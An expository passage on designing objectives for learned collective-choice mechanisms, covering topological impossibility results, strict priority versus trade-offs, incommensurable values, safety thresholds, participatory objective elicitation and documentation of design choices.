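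The proof for two people only requires counting turns. If Ben's direction stays fixed while Ann's turns once around the compass, the group's direction changes continuously and ends where it began, so it makes some whole number of turns, *k*. Since the rule treats them alike, turning Ben's direction while Ann's stays fixed also gives *k* turns. If both turn together, they agree throughout, so unanimity requires the group's direction to turn exactly once. But letting Ben lag further and further behind gradually changes this joint turn into a turn by Ann followed by a turn by Ben, which gives 2*k* turns. A whole number can't change gradually, so the total must stay the same. That means 2*k* = 1, which is impossible for a whole number *k*.

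Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, shows that the obstacle remains for any fixed number of people above one, with exceptions only among preference spaces too complicated to build from finitely many pieces. Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin (1994), in *Topological aggregation of preferences*, extend the result to a continuum of people. Guillaume Chèze proves that two further paradoxes are unavoidable in this framework, even if equal treatment and unanimity aren't required: the no-show paradox, in which a person does better by staying away, and the twin paradox, in which she does worse when someone with the same preferences joins in.

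Changing the space of preferences does help. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, prove that a suitable rule exists exactly when the space is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. A disc is contractible, unlike a circle. Averaging works if Ann and Ben must both choose a direction between north and east. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* shows that preferences with a single most-preferred point also form contractible spaces. If people can report how strongly they want to move, including not at all, the rule can average their arrows. Two opposite arrows of equal length then produce no movement, which the original assumptions did not allow.

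The theorem does not apply to most learned voting rules, because their ballots are rankings of a few options. Lauwers points out that continuity is an empty requirement when all preferences are either identical or plainly different. The theorem does apply to linear rewards if only the direction of the weights matters. Any rule that takes the voters' weight vectors, treats voters alike and returns the shared direction when they all agree must jump somewhere. If the rule adds up the vectors, it jumps where they cancel, as when half the voters want the exact opposite of the other half. It is therefore unreasonable in some cases to ask for a mechanism that never jumps, and a designer may do better to find out where the jumps are and how many people are near them.

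### Trade-offs and strict priority

A smooth objective that rises with both safety and comfort sets a rate of exchange between them, at least for small changes. In a weighted sum this rate is constant, so enough comfort can make up for any loss of safety. Other smooth formulas set a limit. In the objective

safety + 5(1 − *e*^(−comfort)),

comfort can never add more than 5, so it can't make up for a loss of more than 5 units of safety. Starting from zero comfort, though, any smaller loss has a price.

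Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights can't be traded off in this way, because they are constraints on what anyone may do to another person rather than goals. Suppose a platform could prevent the exposure of two people's private messages by publishing a third person's. If the training objective penalises each violation, publishing scores better because it leads to one violation instead of two, and a heavier penalty widens the gap. Nozick would still forbid publishing. A designer who agrees with him has to exclude the action from the mechanism's options, since raising the penalty won't prevent it. Nozick left open whether a catastrophe could justify an exception.

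John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the government of a reasonably prosperous society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, never for economic gain. He conceded that this strict priority cannot be exactly right in general, but thought it might be a good approximation under certain conditions. The strict rule may therefore be the approximation and a more gradual rule closer to what the designer believes, which reverses the usual relationship.

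Some values may not be comparable at all. Suppose a council has to choose between a memorial garden and a playground and judges neither better than the other. Many people would say that adding a bench to the garden still does not make it better than the playground. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of values that have no common measure. No single score can reproduce it, because if the garden and playground have equal scores, any improvement to the garden puts it ahead. A network trained on one score will always find a winner or an exact tie. A designer could instead have the mechanism return every option that is not clearly worse than another, and let people choose among them.

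The standard objection to strict priority is that it lets trivial gains outweigh enormous ones. If safety comes first, a mechanism must give up any amount of comfort to reduce a risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. When safety varies continuously, exact ties almost never occur, so comfort hardly ever affects the choice. The problem is worse when safety is estimated. If one outcome has a measured safety of 2.001 and another 2.000, with a margin of error of 0.01, strict priority selects the first regardless of comfort, even though the difference may be only measurement error.

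Ignoring small differences in safety is an obvious repair, but it can produce a cycle, for example when differences of up to 0.1 count as ties and comfort breaks them.

| Option | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.00 | 10 |
| Q | 2.08 | 5 |
| R | 2.16 | 0 |

P beats Q and Q beats R, both on comfort, but R beats P on safety because they differ in safety by 0.16. These preferences form a cycle. The designer could avoid it by setting a fixed minimum for safety, such as 2, and choosing the most comfortable option that meets it.

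Laufer and colleagues point out that such minimums have no influence once an option meets them. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will usually build the smallest number allowed. They compare a private company that runs a city's transport to maximise profit, subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both account for access and cost, but they can provide very different services. Making a value the sole objective can also go wrong, since the safest car, for example, is one that never moves.

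For most criteria, setting a minimum and allowing trade-offs above it is easier to defend than using a weighted sum or strict priority alone. The designer then has to justify the minimum and the rate at which criteria are traded off above it.

### Who should choose the objective

These questions have no technical answer, so it matters who decides them. In the Democratic AI experiments, people voted on mechanisms they had tried. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, ask people about the objective directly. Usually, people report how much they value each item, and the designer maximises total value. In their approach, people also report how much weight they give to other aims, such as reducing inequality, and the designer maximises the total of scores that combine both.

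Suppose Ann and Ben share one divisible item, which is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Ben. The usual approach gives it all to Ann. Now suppose each loses 0.2 for every unit of value by which the other is better off, and 0.1 for every unit by which the other is worse off. Giving everything to Ann then leaves her with 10 − 1 = 9 and Ben with −2, a total of 7. If Ann gets three eighths of the item and Ben gets the rest, each has 3.75 and the total is 7.5, the highest possible.

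Shirali and colleagues measure the effects in three ways. The loss is the fall in total value by the old standard, which is 2.5 here. The gain is the rise in total value by the new standard, which is 0.5. The individual trade-off is the largest factor by which anyone's value shrinks, which is about 2.7 here, for Ann. They prove that the loss grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on how many people take part. In some settings, the ratio of gain to loss can be arbitrarily large. However, the individual trade-off can grow in proportion to the number of participants, so a modest total loss may fall mainly on one person.

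People can also misreport their preferences to influence the objective. If Ben really loses only 0.1 for each unit by which Ann is ahead, the total is highest when Ann gets everything. If he claims 0.2, he gets five eighths of the item. Shirali and colleagues discuss designs for eliciting these preferences truthfully. The designer also keeps considerable control, because she decides which aims people can choose from and adds up their scores with equal weight. A supporter of maximin could object to that sum for the same reasons as before.

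In later work that An and Du describe, Shirali and others study when one policy can serve several types of user with different preferences. Under some conditions the best single policy maximises the average reward over the types, but finding it may require knowing each annotator's type, which developers often don't know. An and Du list the choice of axioms and loss weights as an open governance problem, and ask how people could see and contest those choices. A written set of principles for an AI system raises the same issue, because someone has to choose the principles and decide which prevails when they conflict.

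Other people need enough information to challenge the decision, whoever makes it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that documentation for optimisation could follow the example of existing standards for datasets and models. The designer of a learned mechanism should publish the criterion and the substitute, the final temperature together with the typical margin size, and any penalty weights. She should also say who chose them and why. "We used this temperature because training was unstable below it" is an acceptable reason to give, but it does not justify the effects on people.

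She should also describe those effects in terms of people's welfare, because most of the people affected could judge whether a trade-off is fair, but few could judge the formula. For example, with ten people at a welfare of 2 each, a Kolm-Pollak objective with a sharpness of 2 counts taking one unit from one person as an improvement if each of the other nine gains more than about 0.62.
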